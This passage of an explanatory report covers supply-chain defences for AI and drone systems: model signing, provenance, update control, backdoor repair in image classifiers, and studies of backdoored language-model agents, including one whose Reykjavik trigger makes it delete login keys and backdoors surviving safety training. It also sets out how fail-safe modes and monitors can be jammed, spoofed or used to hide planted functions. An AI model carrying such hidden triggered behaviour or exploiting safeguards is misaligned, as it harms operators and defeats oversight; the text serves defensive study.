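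Tools for doing this with trained models are recent. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies advised organisations to use digital signatures and to track the provenance of the data used to train and run their AI systems. Using the tool and following the advice are both voluntary. In January 2026 Reese and colleagues recommended checking the provenance of models as one layer of defence, along with sourcing data carefully, filtering inputs and monitoring continuously.

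A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly these bytes, but not how the network behaves. If a supplier's employee trained the yellow-sticker backdoor into the gauge reader before the release, the supplier's signature on the backdoored file is still valid. An attacker who steals the key can also sign any file. The Defense Science Board's 2017 report calls trust based on a company's reputation the weakest form of assurance, because it has nothing to do with the product or how the company made it.

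Provenance records are more informative, but they depend on the honesty of the people who write them and are hard to maintain for old equipment. The Board estimated that about 70% of the electronics in a weapons system are obsolete or out of production before the system enters service. The military may then have to buy spare parts from distributors, which makes the parts' origin harder to trace. Records are most useful after somebody finds malware, because they show which other products contain the same data or component.

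Controlled updates limit how far a bad release can spread. An operator can require two people to approve each update, install it on one drone first, and wait a week before updating the others. This catches malware that acts soon after installation, but not malware that waits for a date six months away. The operator also needs to be able to restore the previous version, but a drone that accepts any old version with a valid signature will also accept one with a known flaw, as computers did when BlackLotus attacked them. To prevent this, the operator can keep a short list of permitted versions and remove a version when somebody finds a serious flaw in it.

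### Removing a backdoor after finding it

A programmer can delete a malicious line found in written code and rebuild the program, but a trained network has no such line. The cleanest repair is to train a new network on data that the buyer trusts. This may cost too much, so researchers have looked for ways to repair the old one.

TrojAI scored these repairs by a measure called fidelity. For a trojaned network, it is

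(share of the attack success rate removed) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before)

If a repair cuts a backdoor's success rate from 95% to 19% and the network's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean network, only the accuracy factor counts, so a method also loses points if it damages clean networks.

The table gives the results of three methods on image classifiers in a 2024 round.

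| Method | Attack success left | Accuracy, trojaned networks | Accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove some weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Reject suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correct the activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

A team led by SRI developed the second and third methods. In the third, an additional network compares the suspect network's activations on a new picture with its activations on 300 clean pictures, then adjusts them to give the right answer. Reese and colleagues also give its fidelity as 0.94 elsewhere in their report. The method leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the correction has to run on every picture the network processes. The remaining 7% gives an attacker about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

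The SRI team trained its additional network on 288 classifiers, half of them trojaned with patch triggers, so the result may not hold for other kinds of trigger. In a separate test, using clean pictures from a different domain raised the remaining attack success from 18% to 29%.

Another TrojAI method, selective amnesia, does change the weights. The defender first retrains the network on clean pictures with random labels, until it no longer performs its ordinary task or responds to the backdoor's trigger. Retraining on a small set of correctly labelled pictures then restores the ordinary task. The defender does not need to know the trigger, and nothing in the correctly labelled pictures trains the network to respond to it again.

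Reese and colleagues nevertheless concluded that complete removal is still unsolved. Repairs can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. The methods described earlier that offer mathematical guarantees apply only where the relationship between inputs and answers is simple.

#### Backdoors in language models

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that ordinary safety training can fail to remove a backdoor from a language model, a result summarised in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). Some backdoors survived reinforcement learning, adversarial training and training on good examples. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. The finding applied to the training methods of the time, and researchers have since tried methods aimed specifically at backdoors.

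In one of these methods, the defender doesn't know the original trigger, so they add a second backdoor by training the model to respond to a new one. They then train the model to behave normally when the new trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the original backdoor.

Huang and colleagues tested this in 115 experiments on agents built on Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. In one of their backdoors, the agent deleted a directory of login keys if its instructions gave the user's location as Reykjavik. Adding a new backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In some other cases, the original trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. Forty runs went on to remove the new backdoor, and in 35 of them the original's success rate ended below 5%. Backdoors were more resistant when an attacker had planted two to four together. Adding the new backdoor erased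 only about 36% of these, although removing it then cleared 19 of 21.

The agents' behaviour improved more than their internal state did. One repaired agent that the researchers examined behaved normally when the original trigger appeared, but its intermediate layers still contained signs of recognising the trigger.

These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate what a defender could achieve against a careful attacker. The original backdoors made the agent announce the trigger with phrases such as "Magic location detected!", and triggers of the same type shared a phrase, which may have made it easier for the new backdoor to overwrite the old one. All the experiments used one model and one set of tasks, and the attackers did not design their backdoors to survive retraining. Most importantly, the researchers could measure whether the repair had worked because they knew the original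 triggers, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot run that test.

### When the safeguard is the target

The main objection to these safeguards is that each gives an attacker something new to exploit. In 2016, the Defense Science Board gave "fail-safe and return-to-base modes subject to compromise by an adversary" as its example of a weakness in the requirements.

The search-and-rescue drone described earlier hovers for ten seconds and then flies home if its radio link fails. Someone with a cheap jammer can end every search this way without altering the drone's software. If the attacker also falsifies the positioning signal, the drone could fly to a field the attacker chose instead. Malware on board could also trigger the flight home by reporting a false fault. The backup controller is also a good place to hide a planted function, because it seldom runs and every other safeguard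 relies on it.

Engineers can respond by removing modes that the mission does not need, and the Board recommends examining the requirements for this purpose. They can also choose a recovery action that depends on as little as possible. A drone needs a reliable position to fly home, but may need only its height and speed to land where it is, though it may then land on a road or in hostile territory. If only the radio link has failed, the drone could instead continue its mission. A jammer then achieves less, but the operator can't stop the drone if it is misbehaving.

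A monitor can also wait for a second, independent sensor to confirm a problem before taking over. This makes false takeovers harder to cause, but slows the reaction. In the boundary example, raising the reaction time from 0.5 to 1 second increases the stopping distance from 17 to 28 metres. With the same 3-metre margin, the drone could fly at full speed in about 14% of the 100-metre site, compared with 36% before.

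Engineers can keep hostile code away from the monitor and the backup by giving them a separate processor, their own sensors and the only connection to the motors. On a small drone, the extra weight and power use reduce flight time. A verified kernel can make the second processor unnecessary, but then the safeguard depends on the assumptions of the kernel's proof, including that the hardware behaves as specified.

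The Board's recommendations for autonomous systems combine several of these measures. It wanted the Pentagon to require self-monitoring, redundancy, comparison with baselines, and operator alerts for spoofing or intrusion. It also recommended backup sources of position and time, protection for the channels that carry commands and updates, and red teaming at every stage of development. Red teams should attack the recovery modes as well as the normal ones.

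An alert to the operator can't replace an automatic backup. The Board noted that people busy with another task are poor at suddenly taking control and diagnosing a complex problem. In the boundary example, a drone flying at 8 metres per second, 20 metres from the edge, reaches it in 2.5 seconds, which leaves an operator very little time to understand the alarm and respond.
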